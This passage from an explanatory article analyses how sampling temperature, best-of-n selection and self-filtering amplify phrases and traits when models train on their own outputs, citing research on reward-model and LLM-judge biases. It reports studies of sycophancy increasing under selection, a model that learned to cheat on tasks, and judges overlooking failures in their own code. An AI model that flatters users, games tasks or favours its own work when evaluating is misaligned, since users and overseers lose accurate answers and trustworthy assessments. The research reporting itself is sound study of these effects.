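| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 95.2 → 70.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 95.5 → 68.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 91.0 → 57.4 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 94.4 → 67.4 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |

Beam search, like greedy decoding, looks for the most probable text, but it keeps several candidates as it generates. Both methods produced repetitive text from the start.

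The row for temperature 0.9 is the best evidence here for compounding. At generation 0, GPT-2's diversity was within about one point of the human score, so a check of that batch alone would have found nothing wrong. Nine generations later, GPT-2 had lost more than 70% of that diversity, and SmolLM2 had lost almost as much. By the formula, the effective temperature after nine rounds is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and one would expect small models sampled at that temperature to repeat themselves heavily.

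The diversity score in this table, where temperature looks much worse than truncation, measures only repetition within a text. A persona's catchphrase repeats across answers. Drayson and colleagues also measured that kind of repetition, using Self-BLEU, a score that rises as the texts in a collection become more alike. For SmolLM2, it rose from between 42 and 49 to about 61 under temperature 0.9, top-k and top-p. The human texts score 43. For GPT-2, temperature was clearly worse, raising the score from 33 to 55, while top-k raised it only from 39 to 42 and top-p lowered it slightly. So truncation does not reliably protect against the kind of repetition that matters most for a persona.

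Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation kept diversity high in both models, but GPT-2's text ended up almost entirely unlike human writing. This rule is neutral in theory, but a weak model gives some probability to tokens that make no sense, and without truncation these enter the training data and build up from one generation to the next. Text can therefore score high on diversity and still be incoherent. SmolLM2, the newer and larger model, avoided most of this problem and stayed closer to human writing under this rule than under any other.

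The experiment shows that a slightly lowered temperature can do great harm over many rounds. It does not show how fast this would happen to a character, because current assistants are far larger than either model, and persona data consists of answers in a consistent voice, not continuations of encyclopedia articles.

### Watching a single phrase spread

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, counted individual phrases, which is closer to how one would look for a verbal tic. In each round, StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, continued the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and Liu and Han trained a fresh copy of the model on 2,100 of the continuations. At a temperature of 0.7, the phrase "In addition to being" appeared in 2.0% of the texts after one round of training, 3.4% after two and 6.3% after three. In a comparable run at temperature 1, the most common four-word phrase appeared in 0.9%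 of texts after three rounds.

The stock phrase "In addition to being" nearly doubled in frequency with each round, which fits the theory well, as does the phrase's blandness. But this was one run, and the phrase stands out only because it became the most frequent. Before any training, the most common phrase was "one of the most", at 1.6%. Phrases that belong in different places in a sentence do not compete directly, so the most common phrase at the start need not be the one that grows most.

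Liu and Han's main finding is that reusing a random seed can distort such experiments. A *seed* is the number from which a computer generates its random draws. If a developer gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of requests, every request receives the same draws, and reusing the seed in the next round repeats them. The tokens those draws favour are then chosen repeatedly. At temperature 1, this took the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" from 0.3% of texts to 100% in three rounds. With a separate seed for each request, no such phrase spread. At temperature 0.7, the shared seed made no difference to how fast variety declined. A phrase that suddenly takes over a model's output may therefore come from a mistake in the sampling code rather than from temperature or the model's favourites.

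### Why developers still lower the temperature

People usually sample at low temperature to improve the quality of the text. At every step, a model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, and its probabilities for the unlikely ones are unreliable. One nonsensical token can make the rest of an answer incoherent, and a model trained on persona data full of such answers would learn to write them.

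Models vary widely in how much protection they need. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about business. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six mostly failed by rambling until they hit the length limit or by never stating an answer, and rarely by making more mistakes of the ordinary kind. Truncation fixed most of these failures. On the four fragile models for which La Rosa compared truncation methods, the best method brought accuracy at 1.3 to within six points of its level at 0.7.

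The results give much less reason to truncate at ordinary temperatures. Between 0.6 and 1.0, the usual range of defaults, 12 of the 13 models kept their accuracy. Among the six robust models with a full comparison, truncation at 0.7 or 1.0 never gained more than 3.3 points over plain sampling, although with only 50 questions per test, La Rosa could not rule out a gain of up to 9. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8 points on the multiple-choice questions at a temperature of 1 and recovered them with truncation.

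This suggests checking whether the model stays coherent at temperature 1 before lowering the temperature for persona data, since lowering it reduces variety. However, La Rosa tested only questions with a single correct answer, and a long answer in character gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

Developers can also combine truncation, which removes the nonsense, with a temperature above 1, which evens out the options that remain. In the example with 95 alternatives, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the favourite phrase from 5% to 3% in one round. Zhang, Bai and colleagues sampled training solutions at a temperature of 2 while allowing only the ten most likely tokens at each step. After training on them, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 49.7% of the test problems at the first attempt, up from 42.4%. Without truncation, about 62% of the solutions sampled at that temperature contained no usable code.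 Nobody in these studies tried the combination on persona data, where the ten most likely tokens may all belong to the same few stock openings.

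## What does keeping only the best of several drafts do?

In the long run, low temperature strengthens only the expressions a model is already most likely to produce. Choosing among finished drafts can strengthen anything that scores highly, including a phrase the model rarely uses.

In best-of-n, the model writes n independent drafts for each message, and the developer trains it only on the highest-scoring one. The scorer may be the model itself or a separate *reward model*, trained on people's choices to predict which response they would prefer. If the model fits the kept drafts perfectly, a single draft will then score as well as the best of n did before.

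Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the new probability of a draft y, assuming that no two different texts get the same score:

P_new(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The subtraction leaves the cases where none of the n drafts scores above y and at least one scores exactly y. Only the ranking matters, so the highest-scoring draft replaces the others even if it wins by a tiny margin.

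### How far one round moves the model

Suppose a best-of-4 draft is compared with one new draft from the original model. Each of the five drafts is equally likely to score highest, and four of them were candidates for the best-of-4 draft, so the best-of-4 draft wins 4 times in 5. In general, the best of n drafts wins n/(n + 1) of the time when scores are continuous, and ties can only lower that rate.

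Keeping the best of n drafts produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four drafts. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which many earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one of them. Best-of-4 produces the preferred output 15 times in 16, and the divergence is 0.46. With more drafts, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the bound grows without limit.

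A small divergence suggests that the model has kept its general abilities, but a rare trait can still change a lot. If a scorer rewards only a phrase that 5% of drafts contain, best-of-4 nearly quadruples the phrase's rate at a divergence of just 0.12. The divergence is small because it averages over all texts, most of which never contained the phrase.

Some developers instead generate drafts until one passes a minimum score. For the same gain in score, this changes the distribution of outputs more than best-of-n does. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, a threshold that 40% of drafts pass gives the same 80% win rate as best-of-4, but with a higher divergence of 0.92.

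### From 5% to 96% in three rounds

Selection has its strongest effect when the scorer always prefers drafts with a certain trait. A draft without the trait then survives only if all n drafts lack it, so a trait rate of p becomes

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of drafts open with "What a fascinating question" and the developer keeps the best of four, always preferring a draft with that opening. All four drafts lack it 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so 19% of the kept answers have it. If the model learns each round's rate exactly, the share rises to 56% after a second round and 96% after a third. Three rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-64, because the exponents multiply (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

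With low-temperature sampling, a rival phrase at 10% eventually displaced one at 5%. If a scorer always prefers the 5% phrase, the rival's higher probability no longer gives it an advantage. Under the same scorer, even a quirk that appears in one draft in a thousand reaches 0.4% after one round, then 1.6%, 6%, 23% and 64% over the next four. A developer who read 300 answers after the first round would expect to see it about once.

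Selection can also remove a model's most common habit, which low temperature would make even more common. If the scorer always ranks drafts with a trait last, the chosen draft has the trait only when all n drafts do, so the trait's rate falls from p to pⁿ. One round of best-of-4 would reduce a habit found in 40% of drafts to under 3%.

If a model gives nearly the same answer four times, the scorer has almost nothing to choose between, so selection has little effect. Beirami and colleagues found that on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", best-of-n moved Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, much less than the formula's upper bound. Mode collapse and low temperature both make drafts more alike, so they can weaken the effect of selection as well as add to it.

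### When the scorer only leans towards a trait

Real scorers respond to many things at once, and one phrase may only tip the balance. Ferbach and colleagues model this with a *K-choice rule*. The model writes K drafts, and the chance of keeping draft xₖ depends on its reward r:

P(keep xₖ) = e^r(xₖ) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)]

A draft with a higher reward is more likely to be kept, but it can still lose. If the phrase multiplies e^r by 1.5, a draft with the phrase beats one without it in 60% of pairs. The table starts from a rate of 5% and assumes that one of four drafts is kept per message, with perfect refitting.

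| How often the phrase wins a pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 19% | 56% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 14% | 36% | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 11% | 18% | 50% |

At 60%, five rounds have about the same effect as one round with a strict scorer. In a small sample, the effect of the first rounds would be hard to distinguish from chance, but after ten rounds half of all answers open with the phrase.

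Both weaker preferences are realistic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models and language models acting as judges, and reports a 60.1% preference for verbose responses and an 89.5% preference for structured ones, such as lists.

The number of drafts matters less when the scorer has only a mild preference for the phrase. With a strict scorer, enough drafts bring the phrase close to 100% in a single round. Under the K-choice rule with a 60% preference, even an unlimited number of drafts multiplies the phrase's odds by only 1.5 per round. The phrase would then reach 75% after ten rounds, compared with 50% with four drafts per round.

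### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach and colleagues show that each round multiplies the probability of a text x by

H(x) = E[ K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K₋₁)) ]

E averages over the K − 1 rival drafts. The fraction without the K is the chance that x is kept, which is always below 1, so H(x) is always below K. With four drafts, no expression can become more than four times as common in one round. A small K therefore limits how fast any trait can grow.

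The average of e^r rises in every round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × variance of e^r / highest value of e^r

The guaranteed gain is thus proportional to the variance. If all drafts get the same score, selection changes nothing. In the phrase example, the variance is small when the phrase is rare, largest when half the drafts have it, and small again when nearly all do, so the increase starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

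Over many rounds, the average reward approaches the highest available value and the variance in reward disappears. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start. This requires the starting model to give those outputs some probability, because selection can only keep drafts that the model generates.

With very many drafts, the multiplier becomes e^r divided by its average. After t rounds the model's distribution is therefore

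P_t(x) ∝ P₀(x) × e^(t × r(x))

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β leads to P₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β), up to the same rescaling. The two formulas match when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as preference optimization with a penalty of 0.1, and each further round lowers the equivalent penalty. A developer who fine-tunes only on good examples is therefore in effect doing reinforcement learning.

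These results assume that the model refits the selected data exactly and that the reward never changes. With exact refitting, an output that had zero probability at the start can never appear. But a real model generalises from its training examples, so training on its most effusive answers might lead it to write something more effusive than any of them.

### Traits that rise because they accompany a high score

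A scorer can make a trait more common without rewarding it. Because H averages 1 over the model's drafts, the change in a trait's rate in one round equals the covariance between having the trait and H. The rate rises whenever drafts with the trait are more likely to survive than drafts without it, whatever the reason.

Suppose half of the curious assistant's drafts are thorough, and the scorer rates only thoroughness. "What a fascinating question" opens 8% of the thorough drafts and 2% of the others, or 5% overall. After one round of best-of-4, 94% of the selected answers are thorough and 7.6% open with the phrase. Over further rounds, the phrase levels off at 8%, because the scorer rates all thorough drafts equally. If the phrase had opened 60% of thorough drafts, it would have leveled off at 60%. A bystander trait's final share therefore depends on its initial share among the top-scoring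 drafts, which a developer can measure before training.

Ferbach and colleagues showed this effect in an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by the K-choice rule, and retrained the model on those. The reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever category it assigned to an image, with no explicit preference among categories. The categories' shares still grew more unequal each round, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

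Reward models for text have many such side preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. On school mathematics, an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised them. Best-of-n would therefore make an assistant more talkative or terser depending on which reward model scored the drafts.

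All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this hedge, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The curious assistant admits to being puzzled in 2 of every 100 answers. Using such a reward model to select drafts would probably make those admissions rarer, even though the developer wanted them.

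### What happened when researchers tried it on language models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested selection on models with deliberately induced flaws. They also prove, in line with the covariance argument, that keeping the top-scoring draft makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring drafts show it more often, and that this effect grows with the number of drafts. Selection reduces the flaw if higher-scoring drafts show it less often.

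Africa and Mani fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the best of several drafts, as chosen by an independent reward model, and ran each model five times. One flaw they measured was sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. It increased in 18 of the 20 runs, but by only 1.5 percentage points on average. When the models trained on a single draft per prompt with no selection, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the single drafts came from greedy decoding, whereas most of the selection methods used drafts sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

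The small increase makes sense because the scores tracked the flaws only weakly, so selecting drafts by score could do little to change how common the flaws were. Africa and Mani sorted drafts into ten groups by score and counted the flawed ones in each. For most combinations of model, flaw and scoring method, the share of flawed drafts varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups.

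Some of the changes Africa and Mani observed were much larger, but selection does not seem to explain them. One test used a model that had learned to cheat on tasks instead of solving them. Training it on its own outputs reduced the cheating about as much with one draft per prompt as with up to 16, and using more drafts had no consistent effect. Africa and Mani think the main cause was the general difference between the generated training texts and the model's usual output, though they say there is still no complete causal explanation.

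The jump from 5% to 19% is therefore what a scorer that rates only one trait would produce. An ordinary reward model may change a given trait very little in one round. All of these experiments used a single round, so they don't show whether small increases add up over several rounds.

### What mixing in reference data changes

Developers can limit the growth by adding *reference data*, a fixed set of texts that did not go through selection, such as human writing or answers from the starting model. In each round, selection raises the trait's rate while the reference data pulls it back towards the rate in those texts, and it can settle where the two effects balance.

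With the same strict scorer and four drafts, the phrase levels off at 49% instead of approaching 100% if half of the training data is reference data that contains the phrase 5% of the time. With 80% reference data it levels off at 12%, and with 90% at 7%. A modest share of reference data keeps the phrase from approaching 100%, but keeping it near its original rate requires mostly reference data.

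Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed divergence of the reference distribution if the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four drafts. They also show that the average of e^r ends up higher than in the reference data, so selection still has some effect. When they repeated the image experiment with two thirds real images, the categories kept roughly equal shares, and the reward rose before levelling off.

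Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, strengthen this result by showing that, above the same threshold, the model converges to a single final distribution from any starting distribution. With four drafts and 80% reference data, the remaining distance to that final distribution shrinks by at least a fifth per round. It is an open question whether the process always settles when the share of reference data is lower and the number of drafts is finite.

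### Raters who disagree

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to drop the assumption that everyone scores drafts alike. They add random variation to each draft's score, which covers both differences in taste and one person's inconsistency. Without reference data, this disagreement does not preserve variety. The model still converges to the outputs with the highest average value of e^r, as if one average person had made every choice. If two outputs are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can change which one the final model produces.

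Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a slightly different setup. Each time they choose among drafts, they judge the whole set with one of two reward functions, picked at random. They prove that under certain conditions the model keeps producing some outputs that suit one reward function and some that suit the other.

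Suppose half the raters like answers that end with a pun and give them an e^r of 2, while the other half dislike them and give them 0.5. Everyone gives answers with plain endings a 1. The model writes many drafts per message.

- If a different random rater scores each draft, as in the model of Zhao and colleagues, puns have an average value of 1.25. Their odds grow by a quarter in every round. From 5%, they reach 33% after ten rounds and 82% after twenty, and they eventually take over.
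- If one random rater judges all the drafts for a message, as in the model of Falahati and colleagues, puns settle at 50%. While puns are rare, a rater who likes them gives each one a large boost, since it has few rivals of its own kind. As puns spread, that boost shrinks, and plain endings gain in the same way from the raters who dislike puns.

With only two drafts per message, both arrangements leave the rate of puns unchanged.

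The protection may depend on the two groups being nearly equal in size. Falahati and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10, with preferences for different categories. They measured variety by the entropy of the category shares, which is 2.30 when all ten are equal. A single preference reduced it to 0.03. Two equally frequent preferences left it at 1.10, and five left it at 1.69. But when one preference determined 70% of the choices and the other 30%, entropy was 0.04, almost as low as with a single preference. A 70/30 split between two categories would have given 0.61, so the minority preference had almost no influence on the result.

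### Scorers that adapt to the model

A fixed reward is also unrealistic if people get used to an assistant's manner, or if developers retrain the scorer on the assistant's recent answers. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the scorer's preferences drift towards the model's average output after every round. They prove that, without reference data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the preferences will take over completely, which they call "winner lock-in".

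In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats pushed the model towards cats. When 90% of the training data consisted of real images, the categories stayed close to even in both cases. This result is more encouraging than their proof alone, which at the experiment's settings applies only when less than about one part in ten billion of the data is generated.

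The experiment is better evidence about selection than about drifting preferences. The scorer strongly preferred one category from the start, and its preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. A fixed preference that strong would probably have produced much the same takeover, as it did in Ferbach and colleagues' airplane experiment, where one category took over within ten rounds.

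## Do models prefer their own phrasing when they choose what to keep?

When a model ranks its own drafts, as Claude 3 did, its preferences determine which traits selection strengthens. If it tends to keep the drafts it was most likely to write, selection has the same effect as a low temperature, even when the developer samples every draft at temperature 1.

### How a preference for likely text acts like a low temperature

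Suppose a model writes draft y with probability p(y), and the chance of keeping the draft is proportional to p(y)^a. The number a describes how strongly selection favours likely drafts, and at 0 it favours none. A draft's share of the kept text is proportional to the chance of writing it times the chance of keeping it:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × p(y)^a = p(y)^(1 + a)

Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so this selection matches sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + a). An a of 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 0.67, and an a of 1 to 0.5. If the developer also samples the drafts at a low temperature, the exponents 1/T and a add. With T = 0.7 and a = 0.5, the total is 1.43 + 0.5 = 1.93, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.52.

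The K-choice rule produces this weighting when the reward is a × log p(y) and the model writes very many drafts. With only a few drafts, the effect is smaller because there is a cap on how much one round can multiply a text's probability.

Over several rounds, the size of the effect depends heavily on which model does the scoring. If each new model scores its own drafts, the exponents multiply, and after n rounds the distribution is proportional to p^((1 + a)ⁿ). If the original model scores every round, each round adds only a to the exponent, which is 1 + na after n rounds. The table uses the earlier example of a phrase with a 5% share and 95 alternatives with 1% each, and assumes a = 0.5 and perfect refitting.

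| Round | Share of the phrase, newest model judges | Share of the phrase, original model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 21% |
| 3 | 71% | 37% |
| 4 | 97% | 57% |

As with low-temperature sampling, only the most likely expression keeps becoming more common in the long run. But a judge rates whole drafts, so this kind of self-filtering sharpens the distribution over whole texts, which favours catchphrases with fixed wording.

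### Why sharpening can improve answers and narrow style

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define *sharpening* as any process that moves a model towards the responses it scores highest. They use it to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback, even though its own drafts contain no new information. Finding the most probable complete response can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a finished draft is easy. A model may therefore assign a high probability to a good answer but rarely produce it, and comparing many drafts makes that answer easier to find.

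In the simplest version of their theory, the score is the log-probability of the whole draft. Reinforcement learning with this score as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β gives a distribution proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), which is the formula above with a = 1/β.

Huang and colleagues also tested selection directly by having models write 50 drafts per question at temperature 1, on tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and keeping the most probable draft. For every combination of model and task, this draft was correct more often than a single random one. For every model, it was also correct more often than greedy decoding on at least one task. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 drafts.

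Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the selected drafts. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was about 19% more accurate on competition mathematics after training than it had been with greedy decoding before training. The gain on school mathematics was under 2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose combinations that had already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

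The same operation can help with mathematics, where it removes mistakes, and harm a character, where it removes variety the developer wanted. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Selection with a = 1 squares these probabilities, and after rescaling the right answer reaches 73%. In the earlier example, the same squaring raised the curious assistant's most common phrase from 42% to 54% of its curious answers and left the rarest expression with 2%. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not style, so the narrowing of style is an inference from the formula. The inference is fairly safe, since they define a fully sharpened model as one that nearly always gives its most probable response.

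Their experiments also showed that selection by total probability favours short drafts, because each further token multiplies a draft's probability by a number below 1. For one GPT-3.5 model, the most probable solutions to school mathematics problems were so short that they left out useful reasoning, and accuracy fell as the number of drafts grew. An assistant that selected its persona data this way would probably soon stop ending answers with a follow-up question.

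Developers who use self-filtering usually ask the model which draft is better instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to each. The argument about low temperature therefore applies to self-filtering only if the model tends to choose the drafts it assigns higher probability.

### Recognition and familiarity

Much of the evidence comes from research on language models as judges. Developers use these judges to compare the outputs of different models, and a judge that favours its own text would distort the results. Researchers call this tendency *self-preference*, and early work offered two explanations for it.

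In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked self-preference to *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. In tests that included news summaries, models that were better at identifying their own writing also favoured it more.

The other explanation is familiarity, which researchers measure by *perplexity*. The more predictable a text is to a model, the lower its perplexity. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each token 0.25, the perplexity is 4. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that GPT-4 significantly preferred its own text, and that judge models rated low-perplexity responses higher than people did. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model,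 so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

These explanations have quite different consequences for persona data. If recognising its own writing simply leads a model to add a bonus to a draft's score, then every draft gets the same bonus when the model chooses among its own drafts. The bonus cancels out in the K-choice rule and doesn't affect the choice. Familiarity differs from one draft to the next, so a preference for familiar text would favour the most typical drafts and produce the p^(1 + a) effect.

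### Separating preference from quality

A model may rank its own answer first because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests this on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and much of this preference was justified. But models acting as judges still tended to favour their own answer when it was objectively worse.

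Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to *rubrics*, lists of yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models judged one another's answers on two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. Pombal and colleagues counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

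On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be statistically clear. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios ranged from 0.83 for the largest Qwen model to 20 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is less dramatic than it sounds because 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. A high ratio could also arise if GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only solutions of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest one. For GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the overall ratio of 6 fell to 1.1 among the hardest solutions. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

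Programs cannot check most of what matters in a character. Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that include tone, using the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model overrated its own by almost 11. Both Llama models scored their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, so it may also be a problem when models judge personality.

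Ansari and colleagues tested for self-preference without needing a correct answer, by comparing how different models ranked the same answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight showed this bias, including the two Qwen models, which wrote the weakest answers and rarely ranked their own first. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

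This is strong evidence that a model ranks itself higher than other models rank it. It does not show that the other judges are right, and the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. A model that treats citing guidelines as part of a good answer will probably both cite them and reward answers that do, which would be a consistent standard rather than a bias. Whether the cause is a bias or a consistent standard, a model that selects its own training data will keep more answers written to its own taste.

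### Some models prefer other models' text

Other designs give much less uniform results. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models judge each other's answers and compared the results with the combined verdict of three strong outside models. The difference depended heavily on the judge's size. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 percentage points higher than the outside models did, while the 14-billion version's was only 2.1 points higher. The 72-billion version gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against a large Llama model, which would look like a slight self-preference if the outside models had not given it 54.5%.

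In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of nearly equal quality. They had two strong models score answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, then paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Twenty other models each chose between their own answer and the one paired with it. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the two answers were shown in reverse order. For comparison, the same models also chose between two equally good answers, neither of which they had written.

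Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it, and three showed no clear tendency. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline rate of 43% for any given answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Asking the most biased models to choose separately on accuracy, depth, clarity and two other qualities reduced the bias by about a third on average.

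Yang and colleagues say that their baseline removes general preferences about style, but this is doubtful. The baseline averages over pairs of other models' answers, with each answer serving as the target in turn, so it mainly measures how often the judge chooses consistently. A judge that likes lists and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. This matters little for persona data, because a model's preference for its own kind of style is what could exaggerate its manner.

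The negative results matter more because a model that disfavours its own text might weaken its habits when it filters a mixed pool of answers. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from unrelated models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a given model favours its own text, and would have to test it on the kind of text it will filter.

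### When the text contains no phrasing of the model's own

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording by having them choose from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing story events, characters, settings and styles. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences, then rated every model's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Although all the models chose from the same list, a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

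Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6, for instance, gave its own an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It dropped to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings.

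Excluding judges after seeing their ratings can bias a result, so Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten judges and let the size of the effect vary among them. They again found no significant self-preference on average, although the judges differed considerably. The study suggests that models do not generally favour their own choice of content. It did not test whether they favour their own phrasing, because the judges saw no prose written by any of the models.

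In the same study, labeling a selection as the judge's own produced a preference that the text alone did not. The average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt called the selection "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it attributed the selection to another language model. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference instead fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, when they revealed the names of the models that had written the medical answers. Telling a model that a text is its own may have a different effect from showing it a list of product names, and judging medical answers is a different task from judging story elements. In either case, a label cannot affect a choice among drafts that all carry the same label. Labels could matter if a developer mixes the model's drafts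 with human writing and tells the model which is which.

### How much of the preference comes from familiar wording

Several experiments suggest that wording accounts for much of self-preference. Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the version with 70 billion. The rewriting left the content mostly unchanged, so more than half of the preference seems to have depended on how the answers were written.

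Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured familiarity more directly by testing whether judges from four families of open models favour text from other models in their own family. This matters for self-filtering because a developer may score a model's outputs with an older or larger model from the same family. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and compared judges, all four families showed a preference. An answer received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others, and Qwen and Yi were equally biased. A simpler comparison of how each judge treats different families was badly misleading. It made Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi not at all, because it tracked the families' quality almost perfectly.

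Text from the same family was also much more predictable to the judge, with an average perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family dropped by 61%. This drop would be expected if familiarity explained much of the effect, but it does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because predictability may go together with other shared features. The remaining 39% suggests that something else contributes.

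Pombal and colleagues also found some self-preference among answers that were all fairly predictable to the judge. They sorted answers by perplexity under each of nine open models and looked at the most predictable quarter. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own answers and other models' answers alike within this group. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench. However, a quarter of all answers is a broad group, and a judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable within it.

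They also asked each judge whether it had written the answer it was judging. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This supports the recognition explanation, but it complicates the argument that recognition cancels out among a model's own drafts. If a model recognises only some of its drafts, only those get the bonus. They are probably the drafts that sound most like its usual writing, in which case recognition would favour typical phrasing much as familiarity does.

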